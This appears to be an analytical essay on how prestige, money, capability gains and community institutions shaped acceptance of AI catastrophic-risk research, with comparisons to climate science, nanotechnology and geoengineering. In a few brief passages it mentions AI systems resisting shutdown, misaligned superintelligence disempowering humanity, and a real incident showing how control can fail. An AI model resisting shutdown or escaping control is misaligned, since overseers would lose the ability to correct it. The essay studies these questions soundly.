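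Part of this account is disputed. In an earlier paper with Matthew Shindell, Oreskes and Conway argued that Nierenberg watered down a 1983 academy report against the views of the other physical scientists on his committee. Nierenberg's son and his co-authors reply that the whole committee agreed on the conclusions, and they deny that scientists in 1980 were moving towards a consensus for action. A defence study from the period predicted 2 to 3°C of warming but concluded that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". The son has an obvious interest, but his team is right that neither this study nor Charney's called for a change of policy. Their article is about the 1983 report, so it does not address the criticism of the Marshall Institute's later work.

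The three physicists seem to have had little effect on climate research, since Oreskes found no paper that rejected human-caused climate change. They had more influence on politicians and the public, who found it harder to tell a famous physicist from a climate scientist. The sceptics of catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, were leaders in AI research.

### Whether scientists understate danger

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists understate climate change more often than they exaggerate it, despite frequent accusations of exaggeration from people who deny climate change. Because scientists value restraint, they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama".

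Their evidence comes mainly from comparing IPCC forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also melted faster than the models predicted. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that could be released by thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The team acknowledges that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, erred in the other direction, forecasting more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed.

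The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose comparison of forecasts the team had used, objected that the theory offered a shortcut to the true state of the science. If readers can assume that the truth is always worse than scientists report, they no longer need to examine each forecast. Others defend restraint because scientists who raise a false alarm may lose the public's trust.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because several of the comparisons cover the same few quantities over the same short period and so are not separate confirmations. Charney's central estimate shows no sign of being too low after more than 40 years. Some recent climate models have projected too much warming, so the IPCC's 2021 report gave their projections less weight. Brysse and colleagues have a good case on ice and sea level, where scientists left out processes they could not yet calculate, but do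 not establish a general rule.

AI research has examples for and against the theory. The AAAI panel's reassurance and the 2015 open letter, which left out extinction, fit it well. The 2023 extinction statement does not, even though many of its signatories were eminent scientists with reputations to protect.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate scientists and AI researchers both called for action on a danger that was mostly in the future, and both found that a famous name could draw attention to a claim but also distort it. The two fields differ greatly in what they can calculate.

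Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming is roughly:

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

S is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, C is the present concentration, and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration. With Charney's figures of 3°C, 334 ppm and 290 ppm, the carbon dioxide already in the air in 1979 would eventually have caused about 0.6°C of warming. His lowest and highest values for S give about 0.3°C and 0.9°C. A sceptic has to dispute the measurements or the value of S, and more data can settle either argument.

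Researchers who forecast AI catastrophe have no such measurements. They also have no agreed theory of how AI systems acquire goals, and the most dangerous systems do not exist yet. The contrast has narrowed since 2026 because investigators can now study real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. These incidents show how control can fail, but not how often it would fail on a large scale.

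The fossil fuel and AI industries also behave differently. In 1991 an association of American coal suppliers spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". People could usually discount what the industry said about climate science because it profited from denial. Doing the same is less useful with AI companies, whose leaders warn of the danger and profit from the technology.

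### Nanotechnology and the lost idea

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about a field he called nanotechnology. It described molecule-sized "assemblers" that would put atoms together one by one and could build almost anything physics allows, including copies of themselves. Drexler hoped for cheap goods and cures for disease, but he also feared that runaway assemblers might consume the living world. His ideas were among those that alarmed Bill Joy.

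Drexler's most important opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. A machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and there would be no room for them ("fat fingers"). The atoms would also stick to the fingers that held them ("sticky fingers"). Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with precision. Smalley replied that cells do this in water, which limits what they can make. In their last exchange, in December 2003, he said Drexler's side had "scared our children".

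Smalley's expertise in chemistry was directly relevant to nanotechnology, so his opinion on it deserved more weight than Stephen Hawking's on AI. He also had a stake in the debate, because he had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology and public fear of runaway machines could have harmed that cause.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It defined its subject by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and so included much existing chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, says that the programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work. He dates the programme to 2003, but that was when President Bush signed a law that strengthened it. An early version of the bill called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but the final law called for a study of "molecular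 self-assembly", which chemists were already working on.

A National Research Council committee carried out that study. It reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's kind of system might achieve, and it recommended experiments. The government had therefore passed over Drexler's idea without evidence that it was impossible.

The prestigious version of nanotechnology kept the name but dropped Drexler's original idea. Something similar happened in AI when "alignment" came to mean making a chatbot helpful. But people who worry about extinction still hold senior posts in AI research, while Drexler's supporters never gained a comparable position in nanotechnology.

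Muehlhauser suggests three reasons why advocates of molecular nanotechnology failed to gain scientific acceptance. They courted the popular press before they had done much technical work, they spoke dismissively of chemists, and the chemists shut them out in return. He calls these rough impressions and accepts that doubts about whether molecular assemblers could work might fully explain the failure. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for AI risk, and he had previously run MIRI.

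The early writers on AI risk made some of the same mistakes. They wrote for futurists first, and many AI researchers found them insulting. AI risk recovered as a subject anyway, probably because AI systems began to work and assemblers did not. A hostile laureate could sideline an idea when its supporters had no machine to show, but by 2023 people concerned about AI could point to GPT-4, and ridicule was much less effective against them.

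### Geoengineering and the speed of acceptance

Geoengineering comes closer to isolating the effect of prestige, because an eminent scientist endorsed research on it while the technology barely changed. In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the ozone layer, published an article in the journal *Climatic Change* on cooling the Earth by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo had done this in 1991 and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

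Crutzen noted that sulphur pollution kills hundreds of thousands of people a year but also cools the planet, so cleaner air would speed up warming. He would have preferred cuts in greenhouse gases deep enough to make injecting sulphur into the stratosphere unnecessary, but he called that hope "a pious wish".

The idea was more than 30 years old, and an academy panel had discussed it in 1992. Most climate scientists avoided it because they feared politicians would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions, and some of Crutzen's colleagues thought publishing the article was irresponsible. The journal printed it with several commentaries, including one by Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who supported research.

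Publication grew quickly afterwards. Christopher Belter and Dian Seidel counted articles on geoengineering from 1988 to 2011 and found that more than half had appeared since 2008. Steady growth of 19 percent a year throughout, with no jump after 2006, would also have put about half the articles in the last four years. The count also included work on storing carbon in soils and oceans, which Crutzen had not proposed. The IPCC's 2007 report and the failure of the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009 gave people other reasons to look for a backup plan.

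Scientists had openly said why they avoided the subject, and Crutzen's article directly challenged that reason, which is better evidence of his influence. The article added little new science but made it harder to call the subject disreputable, as we would expect if prestige makes a subject safer for others. About 30 percent of the articles that Belter and Seidel counted were commentary or other non-research pieces, roughly two to four times the share in related sciences, so some of the growth was in discussion rather than research.

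Crutzen's prestige could help researchers publish on solar geoengineering, but it did not win public consent for outdoor experiments. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon, but indigenous and environmental groups opposed the plan, and the researchers gave up in 2024 before releasing any. Hundreds of academics have called for an international agreement not to use the technology.

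In another of Muehlhauser's cases, prestige helped spread a subject from one university to the next. In the 1980s the conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes in law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989, including those at Stanford and Berkeley. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989. Open Philanthropy spent more than that on Berkeley's AI centre alone, yet even Stanford was slow to follow Berkeley's example. Law professors could write publishable papers with the new method almost at once, while AI safety researchers were still working out their methods in 2016.

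| | Climate science | Nanotechnology | Geoengineering | AI catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when eminent people took sides | 1979: measured carbon dioxide and physical models; 1988: measured warming | Designs on paper, with no working assembler | Known physics and one volcanic eruption | 2014: mostly arguments; 2023: powerful language models |
| Who gave or withheld prestige | National Academy of Sciences, Hansen, then the IPCC | Smalley and a federal programme | Crutzen and Cicerone | Universities, physicists, founders of deep learning, companies |
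| How they handled disagreement | Published reasoning, then formal review with a duty to report opposing views | A public quarrel, then exclusion | Commentaries printed beside the article | Panels and open letters, then an international report |
| Main opponents | Fuel companies and a few eminent physicists | Chemists | Scientists and campaigners who feared an excuse to keep polluting | Leading AI researchers and critics concerned with present harms |
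| What happened to the framing | Stayed on warming caused by people, with disputes over emphasis | Kept the name and lost the original idea | Stayed a last resort, studied mostly on computers | Widened to ordinary accidents and chatbot behaviour, while extinction returned in 2023 |
| Apparent effect of prestige on speed | Modest: 25 years from the Charney report to general respect | Slowed the original idea | Probably faster publication, but few experiments | Hard to separate from progress in AI |

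## Did prestige speed acceptance at the cost of framing?

The claim that prestige sped up acceptance at the cost of framing combines four premises:

1. Research on AI catastrophic risk became acceptable sooner because of prestige.
2. Prestige also changed how people framed the subject.
3. The new framing was worse.
4. Researchers could have won acceptance without that loss.

A claim that depends on several premises can be doubtful even if each premise looks likely. A reader who gives each of four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴).

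Besides prestige, three developments could explain why acceptance came when it did. AI systems became more capable, rich donors paid for research, and people who worried about AI built their own institutions.

### Eminent warnings before 2000

Alan Turing, who laid much of the theoretical basis of computing, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of catastrophe, writing that as machines became more efficient, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer" (quoted in Wang). A few years later I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces Good's idea through Ray Kurzweil and others to today's warnings. However, none of the three early warnings started a field of research on the danger at the time.

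Wiener is the best test of the three. Turing's wartime codebreaking was still secret in 1951, so few people outside mathematics knew of him, whereas Wiener was already famous as the founder of cybernetics and published his warning in *Science*. His case shows that prestige alone was not enough to make the risk an accepted research subject, but not that prestige was useless. In 1960 there were also no capable machines, interested donors or community of worried researchers, and any of these could have been the missing factor. The 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni had eminent participants and some Rockefeller money, and it did not establish the subject either.

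### Philanthropic money

In 2014 nearly all explicit work on AI safety took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, which together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject.

Open Philanthropy then became the largest donor. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for safety-focused AI research at more than $270 million from 2016 to 2023.

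For part of 2022 it had a rival, the FTX Future Fund, which spent money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments across all its causes, one of which was AI. The exchange went bankrupt in November, and the fund closed.

Open Philanthropy has since grown much faster under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations).

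| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all at FHI and MIRI | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending across the field | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending across the field | AI Impacts |
| 2016–2023 | Over $270 million | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI research with a safety focus | Taillandier and colleagues |
| To June 2022 | $132 million | FTX Future Fund, all causes | Future Fund |
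| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Coefficient Giving |

These totals don't all measure the same thing. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, far more than the $205 million that Transformer reported for the period since January 2024, presumably because Coefficient Giving's figures cover more kinds of grant. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put 2024 funding from all donors at about $111 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it alone committed. Nobody disputes the trend, or that one donor dominates. Coefficient Giving provided more than 70 percent of the money that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025, though many of the bulletin's figures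 are guesses.

Prestige can affect who gets funding. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, even though he agreed with many of its most controversial views, and he treated its lack of prestige as evidence against it. As Taillandier and colleagues recount, he explained that he knew little about AI himself, and that few of the people who ought to know better had endorsed MIRI. He also thought that if its staff really had rare abilities, they should have been able to turn them into "impressive achievements/affiliations".

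Open Philanthropy reversed this decision in 2015, and Karnofsky credited *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's open letter with changing his mind. This is the best direct evidence that prestige brought acceptance sooner, because it comes from the person who controlled the funding. But he also came to think that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He had partly stopped treating the silence of eminent AI researchers as evidence, so he was not simply deferring to prestige.

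Donors' money could also help the subject gain prestige. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix that some FTX grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donor's aims. She said on Overthink's podcast *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the community's philanthropies had also helped create grants worth about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, an American government agency whose grants professors can list on a CV without arousing suspicion.

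In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation, whereas MIRI had waited about four years for the same foundation to change its mind. Tsimerman's Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, probably helped, although by then the foundation had a billion dollars to commit and was approving grants faster in general.

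### A community with its own institutions

Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. They asked how the community keeps itself going, and began with the organisations and people that the FTX Future Fund had paid. They then examined four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists in its announcement of a talk on the work:

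- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

The team found that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe how a student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company for moral reasons and keep up with research on the community's forums. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never heard of the forums. Ahmed told Overthink that the community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose results go to journalists and politicians. She doesn't consider this a misuse, since others have long used such institutions the same way.

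The study explains how the subject could grow while most professors ignored it. It explains less about why they stopped ignoring it, because Ahmed and her colleagues looked where the community was most active, not at the departments it was trying to win over. Ahmed told Hendrix that they also found forum users advising each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Those users evidently thought outsiders would trust the work more if it seemed unconnected to the movement.

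Ahmed believes the subject would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars. Events in November 2022 partly test this claim. FTX, one of the community's largest donors, collapsed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. The public saw what AI could do, and interest in extinction risk rose sharply. FTX's money was therefore not necessary for that rise, though Open Philanthropy's may have been.

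### Checking the order of events

Each explanation predicts something different about when acceptance should rise.

| Main cause | When acceptance should rise | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Soon after eminent people or institutions back the subject | It rises even if AI makes little progress |
| Capability | Soon after AI visibly improves | People change their minds without hearing from a famous supporter |
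| Money | Soon after large grants arrive | It falls when a large donor disappears |
| Self-built institutions | In training and informal publication before universities | It continues when outsiders disapprove |

The period from 2005 to 2014 suggests that prestige alone was not enough to win acceptance. Oxford and later Cambridge backed the field, but the whole field was still spending less than $2 million a year by 2014.

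Spending nearly quadrupled over the next two years. *Superintelligence*, the physicists' article and the open letter had all just appeared, which fits prestige as the cause. But deep learning had also been working for a few years, and Selman thought that machines' new ability to see and hear had changed his colleagues' minds. The order of events alone can't show whether prestige or technical progress was responsible. Karnofsky's explanation makes prestige a slightly more likely cause of the spending increase, though not of the change in researchers' opinions.

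The best evidence that AI's growing capability drove acceptance comes from 2020 to 2022. Established professors began telling Krueger in 2021 that they feared extinction, two years before Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared, so neither event can have persuaded them. This evidence rests on Krueger's memory alone, but it fits Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of how they changed their minds, and Morgan and colleagues' finding that deep learning spread between departments with no detectable effect from hiring.

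In 2026 prestige and money both seemed to follow advances in AI capability. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society's president had seen AI advance in their own subject. Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster include rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the soaring revenue of AI companies. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money.

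The community's own institutions predate almost everything else and lasted through years of ridicule, as that explanation predicts. But Yudkowsky already had an institute in 2000, so the existence of these institutions doesn't explain why acceptance rose in 2015 and not in 2005. It may explain why people were ready to take the grants and the students when they came.

The argument that prestige sped acceptance is therefore strongest for the period from 2014 to about 2020, when AI was good enough to make the warnings plausible but not obvious.

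### What a counterfactual history can show

Even if Bostrom had not written his book and nobody had organised the articles and letters of 2014 and 2015, language models might have alarmed professors in 2021. If so, the book, articles and letters brought acceptance forward by six or seven years at most. The true figure is probably smaller, because many academics still dismissed the subject for several years afterwards.

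This estimate assumes that the language models would have arrived on the same date, which is less certain than it seems. Émile Torres told Hendrix that Yudkowsky was integral to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and that Altman has credited him with drawing people into the field. Open Philanthropy's $30 million also went to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Without the early movement against AI risk, the systems that made its case convincing might have come later. Counterfactual estimates are more reliable over months than over decades, because fewer other things have time to change.

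A counterfactual also cannot divide the credit into percentages. If Open Philanthropy needed to see both that AI was starting to work and that respectable people were worried, removing either cause would have prevented the grants, so each would appear to deserve all the credit.

### Who changed the framing

The texts from *Creating Friendly AI* to the chatbot papers leave little doubt that the framing changed. Prestige is a good explanation for the change in 2015, when the organisers of the open letter wanted the support of leading AI researchers and did not mention extinction in it.

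The larger change came around 2020, when "alignment" became a way to make language models useful. Companies would have wanted that regardless of who had signed the letter. In 2023, eminent people moved the framing in the other direction by signing a one-sentence statement that used the word "extinction". Prestige seems to have led to milder framing when organisers needed signatures from people who were unconvinced, and to more alarming framing once some of the most famous researchers were worried themselves.

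### Three complaints about the result

Some of the people most worried about extinction, such as Krueger, say the subject was diluted. Researchers could then believe they were working on the problem when they were only improving products.

AI ethicists complain of nearly the opposite. Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) argued that the movement was driving AI's research agenda and encouraging a race to build harmful systems. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work on very powerful future AI gets far more funding than work on everyday harms. She added that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake their views for a consensus. Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits close to effective altruism spend $10 million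 a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views this left room for.

Other critics object that the subject became too technical. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 *Science* article, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want less attention on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how societies use AI. Jenna Burrell, who has a computer science degree, told Hendrix that letting people with such degrees make all the decisions was dangerous.

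The complaints about dilution and crowding out could both be true only if they concern different audiences. Extinction may have been missing from machine learning conferences in 2018 and widely covered in newspapers in 2023. But no single framing could have satisfied both groups of critics. Krueger thought the 2015 agenda lacked urgency, but an AI ethicist could reasonably have preferred it to the 2023 sentence because it addressed unemployment and privacy.

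Technical narrowing may have been a real loss, but the subject's eminent supporters may not have caused it. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with technology workers, found a similar narrowing in AI ethics. Technologists treated ethics as subjective and gave it lower status than engineering. Ethics work gained some legitimacy when it used numbers and automated tools, but complaints based on personal experience of harm did not. If a field concerned with bias and discrimination also had to become more technical to be heard, the more likely cause is what computer scientists respect in general.

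### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the crowding-out complaint in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

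The table shows how reading about existential risk affected people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so the researchers corrected their results for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
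| AI can cause existential harm | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The only sign of distraction was the fall in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

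This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. It doesn't settle the complaint, because Gebru and Ahmed are mainly concerned with research money and the time of journalists and politicians. Those are limited, so whatever goes to one danger is unavailable for another, even if participants rate both as serious.

Even in the case of money, it is unclear what AI safety displaced. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator that recommended malaria nets. One researcher told Taillandier and colleagues that counting the welfare of people in the distant future turned effective altruists' calculations against the "malaria and deworming agenda". If the donors had never heard of AI risk, more of their money might have gone to fighting tropical diseases, and little or none of it to AI ethics. Politicians' time is a better example for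 the critics, because an hour spent on extinction at a hearing on AI would probably otherwise have gone to another question about AI.

### Whether the loss was avoidable

MIRI shows that researchers could keep their original subject by staying outside universities, because it had no faculty or reviewers to satisfy. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote a 2025 text in which MIRI writes that misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to "disempower and wipe out humanity". MIRI has also kept addressing politics, and the same text calls for an international response that could halt AI development.

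Working outside academia limited MIRI's money and influence. Karnofsky turned it down partly because it lacked affiliations, and when Open Philanthropy funded it more generously in 2017, OpenAI received eight times as much. MIRI also had no doctoral students of its own to take its ideas into other departments. Transformer concludes that the researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

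The trade-off was harsher for academics. In interviews that began in 2016, a computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he worked on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and could not support as many students. Advice to speak more plainly about extinction would have been of little use to him.

MIRI's example doesn't prove that the whole field could have done the same. Its arguments reached donors and professors largely through Bostrom's book, which had Oxford behind it, and through a letter that avoided MIRI's language. MIRI could stay blunt partly because other people were being tactful. Independence from universities also isn't enough to protect a framing, since AI companies had it too and did the most to turn alignment into a way of improving products. MIRI had both that independence and donors who shared its fear.

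By 2020 it was less risky to be blunt. Critch and Krueger published an agenda on existential safety that year, and Krueger became a professor soon afterwards. The organisers of the 2015 letter had less freedom to be blunt. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed the mild letter but would probably have refused to sign a warning about extinction, and without such names the letter might have done less to persuade Karnofsky. But the sceptics signed even though the attached agenda discussed superintelligence and systems that resist being switched off. The organisers could probably have put one sentence about loss of control in the letter itself and kept most of their signatures.

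Researchers could more easily avoid neglecting politics, at least outside computer science. Being at Oxford did not prevent FHI's governance team from studying how governments and companies might behave.
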